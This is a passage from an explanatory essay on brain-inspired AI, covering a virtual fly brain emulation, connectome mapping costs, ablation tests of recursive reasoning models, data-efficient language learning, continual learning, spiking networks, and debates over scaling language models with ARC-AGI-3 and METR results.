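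In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have combined a complete brain emulation with a body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. In a video, the fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The company's more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains where each part came from.

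| Part of the fly | How Eon supplied it |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's simplified neurons, connected according to the 2024 map |
| Vision | A separate published model, which barely affected behaviour |
| Link from brain to body | A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, with effects partly chosen by hand |
| Walking | Existing software trained to imitate real flies |
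| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |
| Escape | Not connected to the body |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed the body's sensations to the brain model and the brain's commands to the body. For example, activity in one type of neuron set the walking speed, and the trained software controlled the leg movements. The fly could not fly and, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, only flapped its wings on the ground.

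Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. They trained another network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked. This shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for an accurate brain model, because trained software can be responsible for most of it. The journal's reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted the team to also try random or scrambled wiring. One pointed out that worms produce rhythmic movements, so the worm's circuits might have contributed to the walking.

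The same test would help to settle how much the brain map contributed to the behaviour of Eon's fly. If the fly still found food, groomed and ate with its wiring scrambled, the map would have contributed little. Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, a brain-emulation organisation, argues that researchers also need to compare the model's internal activity with that of real flies. For now, the demonstration is best seen as a useful combination of existing models. Its best evidence for emulation comes from the feeding and grooming circuits that Shiu had already studied without a body.

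A newer map could improve the link to the body. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. The nerve cord contains much of the circuitry between the brain's commands and the muscles, and Eon had to replace that circuitry with software. After the map's release in September 2026, programmers connected versions of it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly appeared to play a rhythm game, said it had trained on a single song and could not play others.

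### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue comes from the MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025. The map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses automatically, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

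Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Taking the images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the software's tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so at these rates a sample the size of MICrONS's would cost roughly $14 million to $43 million.

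A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, or 2,800 times that of a mouse. Scaling by volume gives:

- imaging: $560 billion to $840 billion
- imaging and correction: about $20 trillion to $60 trillion

The Wellcome plan would keep 20 microscopes busy for five years. A human brain would need 56,000 of them for the same period.

Scaling by volume probably overstates the cost of correction, because human neurons are less densely packed than those of a mouse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million, so scaling by neurons multiplies the cost by about 1,200 instead of 2,800. But human neurons are also larger, which makes each one harder to trace. Better software may matter more than either factor. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tools could reduce the cost of correction to about that of imaging. If that held for a human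 brain, the total would fall to between $1.1 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

Even a perfect map would not solve the worm's problem. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a living mouse, roughly 1 per cent of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings in mammals to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then using them to fill in the missing values for larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it means that copying a human brain would require much more understanding than the idea of a parts list suggests.

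### Would a copied brain be safer?

Some people hope that emulation would be a safer way to create human-level AI. A person's motives depend on the state of their brain, so an accurate copy should have the same motives, including affection, guilt and concern for other people. Engineers would not have to specify these motives in a reward function. They could also choose someone with a long record of good behaviour and ask friends and colleagues whether the copy acted like that person.

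This argument requires a very accurate copy. An emulation might reason well but have distorted motives, and current models are weakest in the systems that affect motivation. Eon's fly, for example, lacks most of the effects of hunger, arousal and hormones. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might change if it ran much faster than a human brain, met thousands of copies of itself or gained far more power than the original had. Human motives are also not always safe, even if they are more familiar than those of a new kind of machine.

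Another objection is that research on emulation could produce a different kind of AGI first. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the possible uses of partial results, and they mention the risk that AI will overtake emulation. Byrnes expects engineers to discover the cortex's learning algorithm long before they can copy a whole brain. They could then build a brain-like AGI and choose its rewards, so it might not have human motives.

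There is good reason to expect this order. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation whose synapses could not change would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. A working emulation therefore needs the brain's learning rules. Someone who knew those rules could try them in a new network without scanning anyone. An emulation would also need a detailed record of one person's whole brain, whereas a few cubic millimetres of tissue might be enough to find the algorithm if Mountcastle was right that the cortex repeats the same circuit.

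It is less clear that wiring diagrams would speed up this process much. Researchers have had the worm's map for forty years without deriving a powerful learning algorithm from it, and Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning without a map of any brain. Emulation also needs experiments that reveal how synapses change, and these seem more dangerous than the mapping itself.

AI developed without much neuroscience could also arrive before either. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible, and the Allen Institute says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". Advanced AI might shorten that time by tracing neurons and designing experiments. But if emulation depends on an AI that can do decades of neuroscience, people will need to make that AI safe without help from emulated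 humans.

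## Do designs borrowed from the brain win in controlled tests?

Most engineers who draw on neuroscience borrow one or two features of the brain and combine them with standard deep learning. If the system does well, the borrowed feature may be responsible, but the cause may also be the training data, the amount of computation or careful tuning.

Researchers can separate these causes with an ablation, removing one part of a system and retraining the rest. They can also replace the brain-inspired part with an ordinary one while keeping the number of parameters, data and computation the same. In one ablation, AXIOM scored higher in most of its games without the exploration bonus that active inference recommends. But an ablation can exaggerate a part's importance if the designers tuned everything else to work with it.

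### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released a small puzzle-solving network that became a good test case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, base the design on three features of the brain: its areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback between them gradually refines an answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. Each has a state, which is a set of numbers that it keeps from one step to the next. HRM solves a puzzle as follows:

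1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
3. HRM repeats these two steps, then turns the slow state into an answer.
4. It starts another round from its latest states, up to 16 times. In training, it compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts its weights.

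HRM also departs from ordinary backpropagation by computing the weight changes from only the last update of each module and treating the earlier updates as fixed. Wang and colleagues consider this more biologically plausible because a brain is unlikely to keep a full record of its past activity.

HRM had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples, without first learning from text. It scored 40.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported scores of 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the 32 per cent score impressive for such a small model.

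ARC Prize also replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The repeated rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going to eight doubled the one-round accuracy. Most of the benefit came from training with repeated rounds. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one in the test still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

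The training data mattered too. HRM trains on the example pairs from the same tasks it is tested on, though not on the test answers. In the test it sees only an input grid and an identification number, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that number and cannot attempt a task that was missing from its training. When ARC Prize trained it on the 400 test tasks alone, leaving out 560 others, accuracy fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. HRM was apparently learning each task more or less separately. Learning from a few examples in this way doesn't require a fast module and a slow one.

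The identification numbers also make HRM larger than its usual parameter count, which leaves out a table with a learned entry for every version of every puzzle, including rotated and recoloured copies (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026, *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*). With 512 numbers for each of 876,407 versions, the table has about 449 million parameters, which brings HRM's total to 476 million. HRM has to learn all the entries, though it uses only one per prediction.

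### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory published *Less is More*, which presents a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) without the brain analogy. Jolicoeur-Martineau complains that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to work out which parts helped, especially as Wang and colleagues had published no ablation table. The simpler version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), treats HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as working notes. A single two-layer network revises the notes six times, then the answer once, and repeats this cycle.

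TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 for HRM. Its network had 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM's, although it needed the same enormous table of puzzle entries. After both models trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, a 5-million-parameter version of TRM solved 87.4 per cent of a very hard test set, and HRM solved 55.0 per cent. The table shows what happened when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature of TRM at a time.

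| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Weight changes computed from the last updates only, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The last change, which restored the training method that Wang and colleagues had defended as more like the brain's, hurt performance the most. At least on this task, backpropagation through a full cycle worked far better.

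*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists TRM as the first-prize winner for papers. However, TRM answers each ARC task by majority vote over up to 1,000 altered copies of the puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues write in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) that it remained unclear how much of TRM's score came from its design and how much from extra computation during the test or knowledge of the particular tasks.

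The ablations are also partly consistent with HRM's original idea, since two states did better than one. Other experiments suggest that the second state is unnecessary. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that HRM performs about as well without its slow module if the fast one has twice as many layers. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a transformer with one state, applied repeatedly, slightly beat HRM at Sudoku, while networks that made a single pass did much worse. Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with HRM's states to see what each contained. The slow state held most of the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast state held the route in mazes. These results do not fit a fixed division between a slow planner and a fast worker.

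Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, provide the best evidence that different speeds can help. Their model has a single state with 512 channels, and each channel *s* changes according to

new *s* = (1 − *a*) × old *s* + *a* × network output

The rate *a* ranges from 1 to 1/49. If a channel is at 0 and the network starts to output 1, a channel with *a* = 1 reaches 1 in one step. A channel with *a* = 1/49 reaches 0.02 after one step and about 0.64 after 49. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels, so a brief change in the output has little effect on the answer.

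This model solved 91.2 per cent of the hard Sudokus. With one shared rate it solved 81.9 per cent. With no averaging it solved 55.0 per cent, despite getting almost all its training puzzles right. Using several rates instead of one added about nine points, apparently because it made the network less likely to memorise its training puzzles. The model also reached 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. So several timescales could be useful, as HRM's designers thought, but they did not require two modules, and networks with several timescales had existed for years. Neri and colleagues tried adding a third level to HRM and TRM and found no consistent benefit, but hardly any version solved a task on their small computing budget, so the test was largely inconclusive.

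### Learning language from fewer words

People learn language from much less data than language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. Language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times that many words.

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. Many of the tests pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Other tests measure how well the model understands text after further training.

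In the first round, the best models used LTG-BERT, a transformer that combines several recent engineering improvements. They did better on the challenge's tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. This shows that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though it doesn't make these models better than Llama 2 at writing or conversation. Training on shorter passages and having a small model learn from a larger one also helped.

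The most popular human-like idea was a curriculum, in which a model starts with simple text and moves on to harder text. It mostly failed, though a few versions brought modest gains. Other attempts to imitate childhood have done no better so far:

- *Conversation.* In the 2025 round, some models learned through exchanges with a second model, much as a child learns from a parent. According to Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, none beat the models in the main 100-million-word track.
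- *Pictures.* No model trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own baselines.
- *Speech to children.* *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech directed at children did not consistently improve grammar.

Some of the successful methods are clearly unlike how a child learns. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide during training. This kind of model can use the words after the gap, which a listener has not heard yet. The winners of all three tracks in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) were also encoder-only models, which normally use the words on both sides of a gap. Some entries in earlier rounds trained on the same text hundreds of times, until the organisers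 set a limit of about ten passes.

These results are good evidence that better engineering can reduce the amount of data models need, but weaker evidence that the human-like ideas are wrong. The tracks for conversation and pictures attracted so few entries that the organisers merged them into the others. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for objects that a child can pick up and ask about. Warstadt and colleagues cite work which found that models with higher scores were no better at predicting human behaviour in language experiments, so the challenge may reward a way of learning that differs from children's.

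### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

People can also learn a new skill without losing most of their old ones, but ordinary networks often can't, because the same weights serve several tasks. Even a network with two weights can show this problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results, and both weights start at zero.

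1. Task A supplies the inputs 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. Training raises both weights equally, so each ends at 1.
2. Task B supplies the inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is −1. Only *w*₁ affects the result, so training lowers it to −1 and leaves *w*₂ at 1.
3. The network now gets task B right but answers 0 on task A.

The weights −1 and 3 would solve both tasks, but nothing in the training for task B moves the network towards them. If the engineer keeps the example from task A and mixes it into the training for task B, training will reach those weights. This method, called replay, resembles the way the hippocampus repeats patterns of activity from recent experiences, often during sleep.

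Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, takes a different idea from neuroscience, that the brain stabilises the synapses on which old memories depend. It adds a penalty for changing important weights:

total = error on the new task + λ Σ *F* (*w* − *w*\*)²

Here *w*\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F* measures the weight's importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights were equally important for task A. If λ*F* = 1 for each and the error is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, training on task B ends with *w*₁ at 0 and *w*₂ at 1. The network outputs 1 on task A and 0 on task B, so it is off by 1 on both.

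The same weakness appears in larger networks. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias trained networks on handwritten digits, two at a time, and then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20 per cent, no better than ordinary training. Methods that replayed stored or artificially generated examples scored over 90 per cent.

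A very simple form of replay may be enough for continual learning. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) kept a balanced sample of old examples and trained a new network from scratch whenever they needed one, which matched or beat many specialised methods. But retraining a large language model this way would take a lot of compute, and the method requires permission to keep the old data. Monty instead avoids forgetting by creating a separate model for each object.

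More recent work on language models includes both brain-inspired and ordinary methods. Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Nested Learning*, cite the brain's different rhythms as a reason to update parts of a model at different rates. They reported that their model, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, but this does not measure whether it would keep its skills through years of new tasks. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested forgetting more directly by adding new facts to a language model while changing only the few memory entries most relevant to them. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after ordinary retraining. They based the method on the general problem of shared weights, without needing a theory of the brain.

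### Spiking networks and energy

Most neurons in the brain communicate through brief, all-or-nothing pulses called spikes. Spiking neural networks imitate this, and their supporters expect them to use much less energy than ordinary networks. An ordinary network multiplies each signal by a weight before adding it, while a spiking network only has to add the weight when a spike arrives and can stay idle otherwise.

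On an older type of chip, a multiplication followed by an addition uses about 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an addition alone uses about 0.9. Each connection in an ordinary neural network needs one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a spiking network runs for six time steps and each neuron fires in a fifth of them. Each of its connections then needs 1.2 additions on average, which use about 1.1 picojoules, or roughly a quarter of the energy an ordinary connection uses.

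This calculation leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory, which can be much more than the arithmetic uses. Yan, Bai and Wong (2024) included it in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks*. For a standard image classifier with six time steps, they found that the spiking version saved energy on most hardware designs only if its neurons were silent more than 93 per cent of the time.

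Tests on special hardware also gave mixed results. Davies and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments with Loihi, Intel's chip for spiking networks. Conventional one-way networks gained little or nothing from running on it, but networks that used feedback, sparse activity and spike timing did some computations with orders of magnitude less energy and delay. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who advocate combining neuroscience, AGI research and brain-like hardware, still list integrating spiking with large pretrained models as an unsolved problem.

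According to press coverage of Flourish, the start-up that wants to run a continually learning AI on 50 watts, a network derived from a fly's brain is ten times as efficient as a transformer. "Efficient" could refer to energy, training data or the number of parameters, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the task and how accurate both networks were. A transformer may also be an inefficient choice for a simple task, so a small ordinary network would be a fairer comparison. To find out whether the fly's particular wiring mattered, researchers would also need to scramble it while keeping the number of connections the same, as with Eon's virtual fly.

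Controlled tests of brain-inspired designs are feasible. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) turned part of the fly's smell system into an algorithm for finding similar items in a database, then compared it with a standard algorithm one feature at a time. The fly's sparse connections worked about as well as dense ones and needed much less computation. Keeping only the most active cells improved accuracy. The biological design succeeded, but on a much narrower problem than the ones transformers handle.

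### What deep learning has kept

The most successful design borrowed from neuroscience is probably convolution. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges in one small part of the scene, and others that still responded when an edge moved slightly. This inspired the neocognitron and later the convolutional networks that LeCun and others trained with backpropagation. A convolutional layer detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image by sliding a filter across it. A 3-by-3 filter needs nine weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million.

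Engineers kept the small receptive fields, the layers and the tolerance for changes in position. They left out the spikes and most of the feedback, and replaced the neocognitron's learning rule with backpropagation. They also gave every position exactly the same weights, which a brain has no known way to do.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) compared convolutional networks, whose design draws on the visual cortex, with vision transformers, which have little built-in information about how images are arranged. The transformers did slightly worse after training on about a million images but better after training on 300 million, so convolution helped most when data was limited.

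Experience replay also has a good record in ablations. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a reinforcement learning program that learned Atari games by storing its experiences and training on random samples of them. In Breakout, it scored about 317 points with replay and 10 without. Mnih's team called replay biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992 to make reinforcement learning more efficient. That was two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Neuroscience may have encouraged engineers to use the method, but it was not clearly the source.

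Transformer attention, which weighs the relevance of different words, grew out of work on machine translation. Shankar and colleagues see a parallel with mechanisms in the cortex, but a resemblance noticed afterwards does not show that the idea came from neuroscience.

Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to borrow from the brain but argues that most breakthroughs in AI were at least somewhat inspired by it. He suggests that the attempts often failed because we know so little about how the brain computes. That may be true, but it makes the case for brain-inspired AI hard to test, because supporters can count successes as evidence and blame failures on gaps in current neuroscience.

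Some of Etter's own examples are more informative. Brain cells generally either excite or inhibit others, but an artificial unit can do both. Networks that follow the biological rule can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition keeps their signals in a suitable range. Networks whose feedback connections share only the sign of the forward weights have come close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. These experiments make it more plausible that a brain could learn somewhat as deep networks do, but they give engineers no reason to expect the biological versions to perform better.

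## Has scaling up language models made the other approaches unnecessary?

Large language models take very little from the brain, yet they can do a far wider range of work than Monty, AXIOM or V-JEPA 2. Some researchers conclude that developers only need to keep scaling them up. Others think the models have weaknesses that scaling cannot fix, most often mentioning novel problems, long projects, learning on the job, learning from little data, and the physical world.

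### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton, who now doubts that language models are the way to AGI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a general method that can use more of it soon catches up. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, not by reasoning like a grandmaster.

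Later in the essay, Sutton says researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. This counts against Monty, which starts with three-dimensional coordinates, and AXIOM, which assumes that the world consists of objects. It counts much less against Mountcastle's hypothesis, because a single learning algorithm for the whole cortex would be the kind of general method Sutton recommends.

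Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) supplied numbers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the computation used in training, *C*, increases:

error ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. Critics can point out that halving the error would take 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times as much. Supporters can answer that the improvement is reliable and requires no new ideas, and that a small drop in error can bring large gains in what a model can do. The formula doesn't show which side is right, because it predicts the error and not what a model can do at that level of error.

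Many people see the success of language models as proof of the bitter lesson. Sutton disagreed in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the models use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from human text, which is limited. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. His objection is somewhat weaker now that reinforcement learning lets language models learn partly from their own attempts at problems, though this mostly happens before release.

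### Novel problems

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail outside the range of their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network that learned to copy binary numbers but saw only even ones, which end in 0. A person would see that the output always matches the input. Given an odd number such as 1111, the network answered 1110, because none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Byrnes made a related claim in 2025 and repeats it in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating people, so, unlike human societies, they cannot work things out far beyond what people already know.

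ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, was a good test of these claims. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. But by the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent.

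Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that shows the model each game and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move, with only the recent moves and some brief notes to help. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

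For Astra, the Foundation ran both versions itself. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" uses the company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
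| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its private reasoning was off. Since there was then little reasoning to preserve, most of the improvement probably came from a better record of the game. The Standard figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, though its score reflects the model and a memory system together.

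Astra was also efficient with the adapter at maximum effort, needing fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency matters more than the number of games solved. However, the score counts only experience within a game, and Astra had vastly more training beforehand than any player.

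Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbols and rules. Astra's play partly supports him. Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it made up, and when another harness let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. But Astra created these symbolic parts itself, whereas the designers of Soar or NARS would have built them in.

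The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, so even a perfect score is limited evidence about messier problems. The Next Web also reported that Astra did no better than the model it replaced on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Mathematics offers problems that are certainly new. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

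Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The older proof used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in them. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said "I don't think any human was about to find this" in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

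This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot go beyond what people know. Byrnes could reply that a person chose the direction, and that Lean can identify a wrong step immediately, so a model can try many steps and keep the ones that work. Few problems outside mathematics and programming have such a reliable checker. The proof therefore refutes the claim that language models cannot solve truly novel problems, but not the narrower claim that they struggle when nobody can quickly check the answer.

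### Long projects

Byrnes's own example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without any human help. He says today's language models fall "wildly, comically short" of this. People would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure how long a task a model can handle. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

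probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 94 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can safely be left alone for 16 hours.

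In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

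The same update shows why this extrapolation may mislead. METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to assess, and none was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason, since it works best when software can check the result.

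Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar contrast in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are not many, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. But the agents had no trouble running experiments, which suggests that their weakness was in deciding which experiments to run or what the results meant.

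Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that the company's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less. Even so, these results are better evidence about whether a model could run a company than success on self-contained tasks is.

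### Learning on the job and from little data

According to The News, LeCun argued in March 2026 that language models have no lasting memory of their interactions and don't learn from new experiences. Engineers can partly make up for this by storing notes and summaries outside the model, and Astra's results show how much this can help over a game. A new employee, however, gets better at the job over months, often in ways that are hard to write down. A model can use notes to avoid known mistakes, but it can't easily gain a skill from them that its weights lack. Researchers testing continual learning have yet to find a way to update the weights at scale without the model losing old skills.

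Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more concerned about how much training a model needs. In November 2025, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but may do less well in a career than a talented student who practised for 100. He called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said it was time for an age of research again, "just with big computers", as quoted by Transformer. Sutskever himself helped to start the age of scaling, with the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

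Driving is the usual example of how little data people need. When Elon Musk said in November 2026 that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. No car yet has level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so Waymo's real mileage alone equals more than 300 lifetimes of driving.

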